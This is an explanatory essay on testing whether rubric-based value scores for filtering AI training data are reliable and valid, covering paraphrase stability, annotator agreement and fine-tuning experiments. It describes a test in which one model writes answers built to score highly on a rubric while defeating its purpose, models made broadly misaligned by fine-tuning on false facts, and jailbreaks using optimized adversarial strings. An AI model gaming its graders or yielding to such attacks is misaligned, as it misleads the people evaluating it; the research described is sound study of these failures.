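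The procedure would need changes for web pages. CoVal has separate criteria for each prompt, but writing separate criteria for each of billions of documents is impossible, so participants would have to write general criteria and test them on sample pages. They should write their own criteria before seeing any ready-made ones, since Hitzig and colleagues warn that the six suggestions may have anchored people's answers. A panel recruited only for geographic spread might include no speakers of African American English, so the developer would have to invite speakers of the dialects the rubric will score.

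## Do value scores measure anything stable?

A rubric's scores can mean very little even when its developer is open about whose values it reflects. Jacobs and Wallach distinguish a construct, the abstract property someone wants to measure, from its operationalization, the procedure that puts a number on it. One of their examples is COMPAS, a program the US justice system uses to estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending. Its documentation defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years. That definition misses people who commit crimes without getting caught and includes people the police arrest by mistake.

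Rubrics make similar substitutions. The 0-to-5 safety scale, for instance, partly uses illegality to stand for harm. Jacobs and Wallach want such assumptions stated and tested before anyone relies on the numbers. Social scientists have standard tests for this, and they carry over to document scores:

| Test | Usual name | Example of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Score the page again | Test–retest reliability | The same page gets a 2, then a 4 |
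| Reword the instructions but keep their meaning | Paraphrase stability | Replacing "endorses" with "approves of" moves pages across the threshold |
| Use another scorer | Inter-rater reliability | Two models flag different pages |
| Compare the criteria with the concept | Content validity | A hatred rubric covers slurs but not conspiracy theories about a minority |
| Compare with other measures of the concept | Convergent validity | Two hatred scores barely correlate |
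| Compare with properties that shouldn't matter | Discriminant validity | The score follows topic, style or length |
| Check what the score is supposed to predict | Predictive validity | Removing flagged pages doesn't change the trained model |

### Repetition and rewording

Scores that change on repetition are mainly a problem with prompted models, which can answer differently each time. *PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) measured this at Amazon on rubrics for rating chatbot answers. It compared six methods of producing a rubric, five from earlier work and one new. With each rubric, a model scored two answers to the same prompt, and the team checked whether the same answer won when the model ran again. Even with the most stable rubric, the winner changed 13.9% of the time.

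Roy and colleagues also paraphrased the rubrics. Scores from the original and paraphrased versions had a rank correlation of at most 0.70, where 1 means identical order.

Dube, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do AI Agents Talk About?*, got a steadier result with an easier task. They studied posts on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. A program grouped the posts into topics, and Claude Sonnet 4 sorted 733 of the topics into four categories: agents discussing themselves, relations between AI and people, human society, and everything else. A reworded prompt with the same meaning produced the same category for 89.8% of the topics (kappa = 0.784). The other 75 or so changed category because of the wording or ordinary variation between runs.

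Claude saw only a short label and ten keywords for each topic, so the test doesn't show how stable the labels would be for individual posts. When three reviewers read 200 posts, their majority label matched the automatic one on 35.3% of them (kappa 0.09). A set of labels can therefore stay stable under rewording but match human readers' labels barely more often than chance.

Some of that gap probably arises because each post inherits its topic's category. If an agent's post about its own loneliness ends up in a cryptocurrency topic, the automatic label will be wrong however good the prompt is. The categories may also be hard to apply, since agreement among the reviewers was also low (a three-scorer kappa of 0.295).

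### Testing the rubric and scorer together

Roy and colleagues argue that a rubric by itself doesn't measure anything. Adapted to web pages, their definition of a measure is

$$M_{J,r}(x) = J(x; r)$$

where $J$ is the scoring model, $r$ the rubric and $x$ the page. Changing either $J$ or $r$ creates a different measure that needs its own tests. The Safe, Topical and Toxic prompt, which lost most of its recall on some other models, is a good example of why.

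The audit covers how well the criteria are written, how reliable the scores are, how well they predict human preferences, and how easily a bad answer can get a high score. No rubric did best on everything. A rubric from the AgentEval method had the highest agreement between three scoring models (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.58) and was the most stable under paraphrase. A rubric from the Auto-Rubric method gave the most consistent scores when repeated, predicted human preferences best (68.7% of pairs, where guessing would get 50%) and was the hardest to exploit.

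To test for exploitation, Roy and colleagues had one model write answers meant to score highly on a criterion while violating its purpose. A second model scored them. A third, which didn't know the score or the strategy, checked whether the high-scoring answers were really exploits. The Verified Fool Rate is

$$\text{VFR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[s_i \ge \tau]\, v_i$$

where $s_i$ is the score of attempt $i$, $\tau$ is the threshold for a high score, and $v_i$ is 1 if the third model confirms the exploit. For example, a rubric that asks for helpful, factual and clear answers may reward a fluent reply that promises a 60-day return period when the shop allows 30. The best rubric had a rate of 30%.

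High agreement between scorers didn't guarantee a low rate. The team then revised its criteria, such as by capping the score of answers with a particular fault. The rate fell from 46.4% to 36.0%, but agreement (alpha) also fell, from 0.531 to 0.519, so a developer who looked only at agreement would have thought the revision slightly harmful.

Most web authors don't write for a rubric, so deliberate exploitation matters less for web pages than for chatbot answers. The test could still expose weaknesses that pages trigger by accident, such as a tendency to pass hateful text laid out like a news report.

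### Sympathy in Icelandic

If people agree with one another but not with a model, the obvious explanation is that the model is wrong. *Hotter and Colder* (Friðriksdóttir, Nielsen and Einarsson, 2025), a study of Icelandic blog comments, seems to contain such a case. GPT-4o mini rated about 800,000 comments on 25 properties, mostly on a scale from 1 to 5, and volunteers then gave yes-or-no answers for a sample of them. In the text of the paper, the volunteers' alpha for sympathy is 0.83, but the kappa between the model and the human consensus is only 0.24.

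The paper's table, however, gives an alpha of 0.53, which means people agreed only moderately, and a kappa of 0.25. The text and table also differ on several other properties, perhaps because they use different versions of the data. The agreement figures come from only 63 of the 460 comments, because the other 397 had a single label each. The human "consensus" for most comments was therefore one person's opinion.

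Friðriksdóttir and colleagues suggest that the problem may be their translation of "sympathy" as *samúð*, a word Icelanders tend to use for condolences after a death. The model could label a comment consoling someone who has lost a job as sympathy when the volunteers would not. Both judgments would then be correct under different concepts of sympathy, and the fault would lie in what the rubric covers.

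The properties with the most double-labelled comments look better for the model:

| Property | Comments with two or more labels | Human agreement (alpha) | Model and consensus (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 585 | 0.52 | 0.65 |
| Hate speech | 429 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Sympathy | 63 | 0.53 | 0.25 |
| Surprise | 23 | 0.75 | 0.35 |

The kappas would probably be lower for ordinary comments, because the model had rated most of the sampled comments 1 or 5. The website also offered to show volunteers how their answers compared with the model's, although the instructions told them to rely on their own judgment.

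Unreliable human labels limit how well any model can appear to do. A standard formula for scores with independent random errors gives the correlation that a study will observe:

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_h R_m}$$

Here $R_h$ and $R_m$ are the reliabilities of the human and model scores. If they are 0.6 and 0.9, even a model that measures the same property as the annotators will correlate with them at only about 0.73. A developer who blames the whole shortfall on the model may replace a good scorer instead of collecting more human labels.

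### Checking the criteria, and what else the score follows

Developers can check some of a rubric's coverage before scoring anything. Roy and colleagues have three models judge whether each criterion describes a single behavior, avoids contradictions, can be answered from the available text, defines concretely what earns a high or low score, and has clear limits. The top level of the 0-to-5 safety scale would fail at least two of these checks, because it doesn't describe a single behavior and can't be answered from the available text. These checks can't reveal a missing criterion, so developers also need people who know the concept well to identify what the rubric leaves out.

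Checking whether a score tracks the intended concept or some other property requires comparisons that hold the concept fixed, like the Wikipedia-style rewording that raised pages' educational scores. A criterion can also separate texts consistently without measuring anything people value. Roy and colleagues point out that length may distinguish many pairs of answers even though the longer answer is preferred only about half the time. Their procedure therefore drops criteria on which the preferred answer doesn't score higher often enough.

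### Harmless data that misaligned a model

Developers who filter by value scores usually expect the filter to improve the trained model. Two experiments from late 2026 tested whether filtering by harm scores does this. Both used fine-tuning data rather than web pages, so their results may not apply to pretraining.

Fine-tuning on bad medical advice can make a model broadly misaligned, as it did in the Alignment Pretraining experiment. *Knowingly Wrong* (Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues, November 2026) tested whether false but harmless data could do the same. The researchers chose 12 facts that a model already knew, such as Britain's vote to leave the European Union.

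For each fact, the team made three sets of questions and answers. The answers in the first set relied on the true fact. For the second, a prompt told the model to answer on the basis of a false claim and never admit that it was false. For the third, the prompt described a world in which the false claim was true. The team deleted the prompts before training, so the model learned only from the questions and answers. One question was whether a phone plan with EU roaming covers a trip from London to Paris. A content moderator would have little reason to worry about an answer that assumes Britain never left the EU.

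Villegas-Suarez and colleagues fine-tuned copies of Qwen3.6-27B on these sets and tested them on unrelated questions. Training on the true versions did not change how often the models misbehaved. Training on the false answers could make them misbehave more often, and for 11 of the 12 facts, answers from the first kind of false prompt led to more misbehavior than answers from the second. Misbehavior was worst in models that asserted the false claim while their internal activations still represented the true one as true.

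The team then ran two harm screens on the sets for seven of the facts, along with medical and financial advice as controls. Llama Guard 4 labelled each answer safe or unsafe, and GPT-4o rated harm from 0 to 100, with a flag at 60 or above. These are the shares of answers they flagged, out of 400 per set:

| Training set | Llama Guard 4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Most-flagged false-fact set | 2.25% | 1.25% |
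| Bad medical advice | 75.8% | 95.5% |
| Risky financial advice | 97.3% | 99.0% |
| Good medical advice | 18.3% | 0% |
| Prudent financial advice | 48.8% | 0% |

The top row amounts to nine and five flagged answers, and most false-fact sets had none. These scores seem to describe the text correctly, because the answers about Britain are harmless, but they failed to predict what the data would do to a model.

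The two screens, Llama Guard and GPT-4o, agree fairly well on harmful advice, but on the harmless controls Llama Guard flags almost half of the prudent financial advice and GPT-4o flags none. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues conclude that Llama Guard reacts to the subject of advice rather than to harm. Without the controls, Llama Guard's 97.3% on risky financial advice would have looked like excellent evidence of validity.

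Scores from a different rubric in the same paper were more predictive. The researchers created increasingly wrong answers to questions about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports, and had GPT-4.1-mini rate them for wrongness from 1 to 10. They sorted the answers into five groups by score and fine-tuned a model on each. In mathematics, the share of misaligned answers rose from 4% for the model trained on the mildest errors to over 60% for the model trained on the worst. General ability declined little.

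A text score can predict misalignment if it measures a relevant property. But these datasets differ in wrongness by design, and real training data differs in many other ways. The wrongness score would probably not distinguish the two kinds of false-fact datasets, since both contain the same false assertions.

The researchers also could not reliably separate them with persona vectors, which are directions in a model's internal activations that correspond to traits such as dishonesty. Within each of the four subjects, dishonesty scores for the training data rose with wrongness. But across all 20 datasets in a test on a smaller model, the scores correlated at only 0.05 with misalignment, because each subject started from a different baseline. Using one threshold for every subject would therefore mostly select data by subject.

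If the damage a document does depends on what the model already believes, the same document could harm one model and not another, and a score based only on the text would miss the difference. A true report of a recent change in the law might affect a model that had learned the old law well much as a false claim would. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues raise this concern about updates, but they didn't test events after a model's training cutoff. They also tested only Qwen and Gemma models. Their experiments concentrated one falsehood in a small dataset, whereas a pretraining corpus would dilute it among billions of pages.

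### A safety rubric against gradient tracing

The other experiment tested the 0-to-5 safety scale itself. Fine-tuning on ordinary instructions can make it easier to get a model to answer harmful requests, even when no example looks harmful. In *Follow the Gradient* (October 2026), Reddy, Abbas and colleagues tried to find the examples responsible. Pratyush Maini, who led the work on the original scale, is a co-author.

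Their method uses gradients. The gradient of a training example is the direction in which training on it would push the model's parameters. The team compressed the gradients of all 939,343 examples in Tulu 3, a popular fine-tuning dataset, and did the same for 43,469 unsafe answers, which they grouped into clusters. In essence, an example $x$ gets the score

$$s(x) = \max_c \frac{\langle g(x), m_c\rangle}{\lVert g(x)\rVert\,\lVert m_c\rVert}$$

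where $g(x)$ is its gradient and $m_c$ is the average gradient of cluster $c$. A high score means that training on the example would push the model in much the same direction as training on unsafe answers.

Reddy and colleagues removed the 20% of examples with the highest scores. For comparison, they removed the 20% that scored worst when Qwen 3 8B applied the safety scale, and also a random 20%. They fine-tuned each model three times on each dataset, then attacked it with harmful requests followed by strings of characters optimized to make it comply. The table shows how often the attack worked:

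| Model | Nothing removed | Random 20% | Safety scale | Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7% | 52.0% | 47.3% | 37.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38.0% | 40.0% | 39.0% | 30.3% |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48.3% | 48.0% | 46.3% | 41.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.7% | 9.7% | 8.7% | 7.0% |

The gradient method performed best every time, with little loss of general ability. The safety scale did only slightly better than random removal, but it did so for all four models, both in the first attack and in a second that spread each harmful request over several messages. The margins ranged from 0.3 to 4.7 points, and most were within the noise of three runs. The scale probably has a little predictive value.

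The comparison is also less direct than it looks. If many examples had the same score at the cutoff, the team chose among them at random. Tulu 3's three collections of math problems lost 15.4% to 15.6% of their examples under the safety scale, as did a collection of programming tasks. Reddy and colleagues take these even rates as a sign that the scale reacts only to surface content. A simpler explanation is that nearly all these examples scored 0 and the random draw removed some of them. If a share $q$ of the whole dataset scored above 0, the draw would remove each of the other examples with probability

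$$\frac{0.20 - q}{1 - q}$$

Setting this to 0.155 gives $q \approx 0.05$. If that is right, the scale accounts for only about a quarter of the removed examples attributed to it, and chance accounts for the rest.

The team's test of other cutoffs on Llama 3.2 1B fits this explanation:

| Share removed | Attack success, safety scale | Attack success, gradients |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 38.0% | 38.0% |
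| 5% | 36.3% | 35.0% |
| 10% | 35.0% | 33.7% |
| 20% | 39.0% | 30.3% |
| 40% | 43.0% | 39.0% |

At 5% and 10%, the two methods are too close to tell apart. The gradient method does better at 20%, where the safety scale has presumably run out of examples to rank. The safety scale's main weakness in this experiment is that it gives almost every example the same score, including the harmless-looking ones that matter most.

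Gradient scores have problems too. The removed examples include a user saying "hi" and receiving a friendly reply, and a plain refusal to help with illegal pornography, neither of which seems unsafe. Reddy and colleagues suggest that short, direct answers may teach a model to comply immediately, but they stress that this is only a possibility. Length alone doesn't explain the scores, since the removed examples were clearly shorter in only 6 of the 11 main parts of the dataset.

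The scores also depend on the model that supplies the gradients. In a separate test, the team used gradients to recognize insecure code that had made models broadly misaligned. They measured the chance that an insecure example scores higher than a secure one, so guessing would give 0.5. Mistral's gradients reached 0.865 when compared with Mistral's own harmful answers and 0.832 with Qwen's. Qwen's gradients reached 0.604 with Qwen's own harmful answers but only 0.247 with Mistral's, far worse than guessing. In the filtering experiment, however, gradients from one small Qwen model were enough to improve all four models.

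### Contested concepts and useful scores

Some researchers would object that these tests assume too much agreement about what a value is. Jacobs and Wallach call fairness an essentially contested construct, meaning that people hold different and sometimes conflicting theories of it. In their view, many arguments about how to calculate fairness are arguments about values, expressed in mathematics that makes it hard for the people affected to take part. The same could be true of hatred, honesty or a good portrayal of AI. If annotators disagree about whether a prayer against same-sex marriage is hateful, a majority vote hides their disagreement, which is the most important information in the labels.

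Someone who takes this view wouldn't accept high agreement as evidence of validity, since a team can get it by hiring similar people. Disagreement that follows a stable pattern would be better evidence: annotators give the same answers a month later, differences between communities reappear with new annotators, and the reasons annotators give match their labels. If people contradict their own earlier answers as often as they contradict one another, the disagreement is probably noise. Someone with this view can therefore still test value scores, but would need to report several scores where most developers report one.

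Others would say that a filter only has to improve the model. Reddy and colleagues use gradient scores only to rank examples for removal, so the scores don't have to estimate each example's influence accurately. For this purpose, the deleted greeting doesn't matter, and the relevant evidence is whether training on the filtered dataset produces a better model than training on a randomly reduced one.

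That is a reasonable standard for a developer who wants fewer successful attacks and describes the filter in those terms. Meeting it doesn't show that the deleted examples were unsafe, which matters if the developer publishes the scores, reports how toxic a language's web pages are, or has to justify deleting a community's writing. A filter can also stop being useful under new conditions. On Llama 3.2 1B, the safety scale seemed to help when the team removed 10% of the data, but not when they removed 20%.

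### A validation study

Suppose a developer has a rubric that scores how strongly a page endorses violence, from 0 to 3. The developer plans to delete every page that scores 3 so that the trained model will encourage violence less often. The developer could test the rubric, the scoring model and the plan as follows.

The sample consists of 300 pages drawn at random from the corpus and another 900 spread evenly across the four scores, short and long pages, and news, history and fiction. The random pages show how often the model errs on ordinary text, and the others provide enough rare cases. Three annotators from communities with different politics label each page without seeing the scores, then relabel 200 pages a month later. The model scores every page twice with the original prompt and once with each of two paraphrases. A second model also scores every page once.

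The controls are three rewrites of each page in a subset of 150. The first is more formal, the second adds neutral text to double the length, and the third describes the same events with the opposite attitude. People should check that the first two keep the original attitude. Only the third should change the score much.

The developer should continue training a partly trained model separately on three corpora: the full one, one without the flagged pages, and one without an equal number of unflagged pages that match the flagged ones in topic, length and type of website. The third corpus is essential because otherwise any improvement could come from having less text about violence. The developer shouldn't remove extra pages with lower scores to reach a round removal rate. Someone outside the project should write the test prompts before training begins.

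Three training runs per corpus may not be enough. In the gradient experiment, a typical standard error was about 1.5 points with three runs, which implies a standard deviation of about 2.6 points between runs. The standard error of a difference between two corpora with $n$ runs each is then

$$2.6\sqrt{2/n}$$

That is 2.1 points for three runs and 1.2 for ten. With three runs, the developer could reliably detect only differences larger than about 4 points, and the safety scale's advantage over random removal was usually smaller than that.

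The developer should write down what counts as failure before seeing any results. The exact limits below are a matter of judgment:

| Test | Result that counts as failure |
|---|---|
| Repetition and rewording | More than 10% of the pages with a 3 lose it |
| Another model | Kappa for "3 or not" is below 0.6 |
| People | The model agrees with individual annotators much less than they agree with one another (a kappa more than 0.1 lower) |
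| Style and length | Either one moves the score more than a third as far as reversing the attitude does |
| Prediction | After ten runs, removing flagged pages isn't clearly better than removing matched ones |

If the rubric fails only the last test, the developer may still use it to describe the corpus but has no reason to expect that deleting the pages will make the model safer. If it passes the last test but fails the style test, the filter may be worth keeping under another name, once the developer has checked whose writing it deletes.
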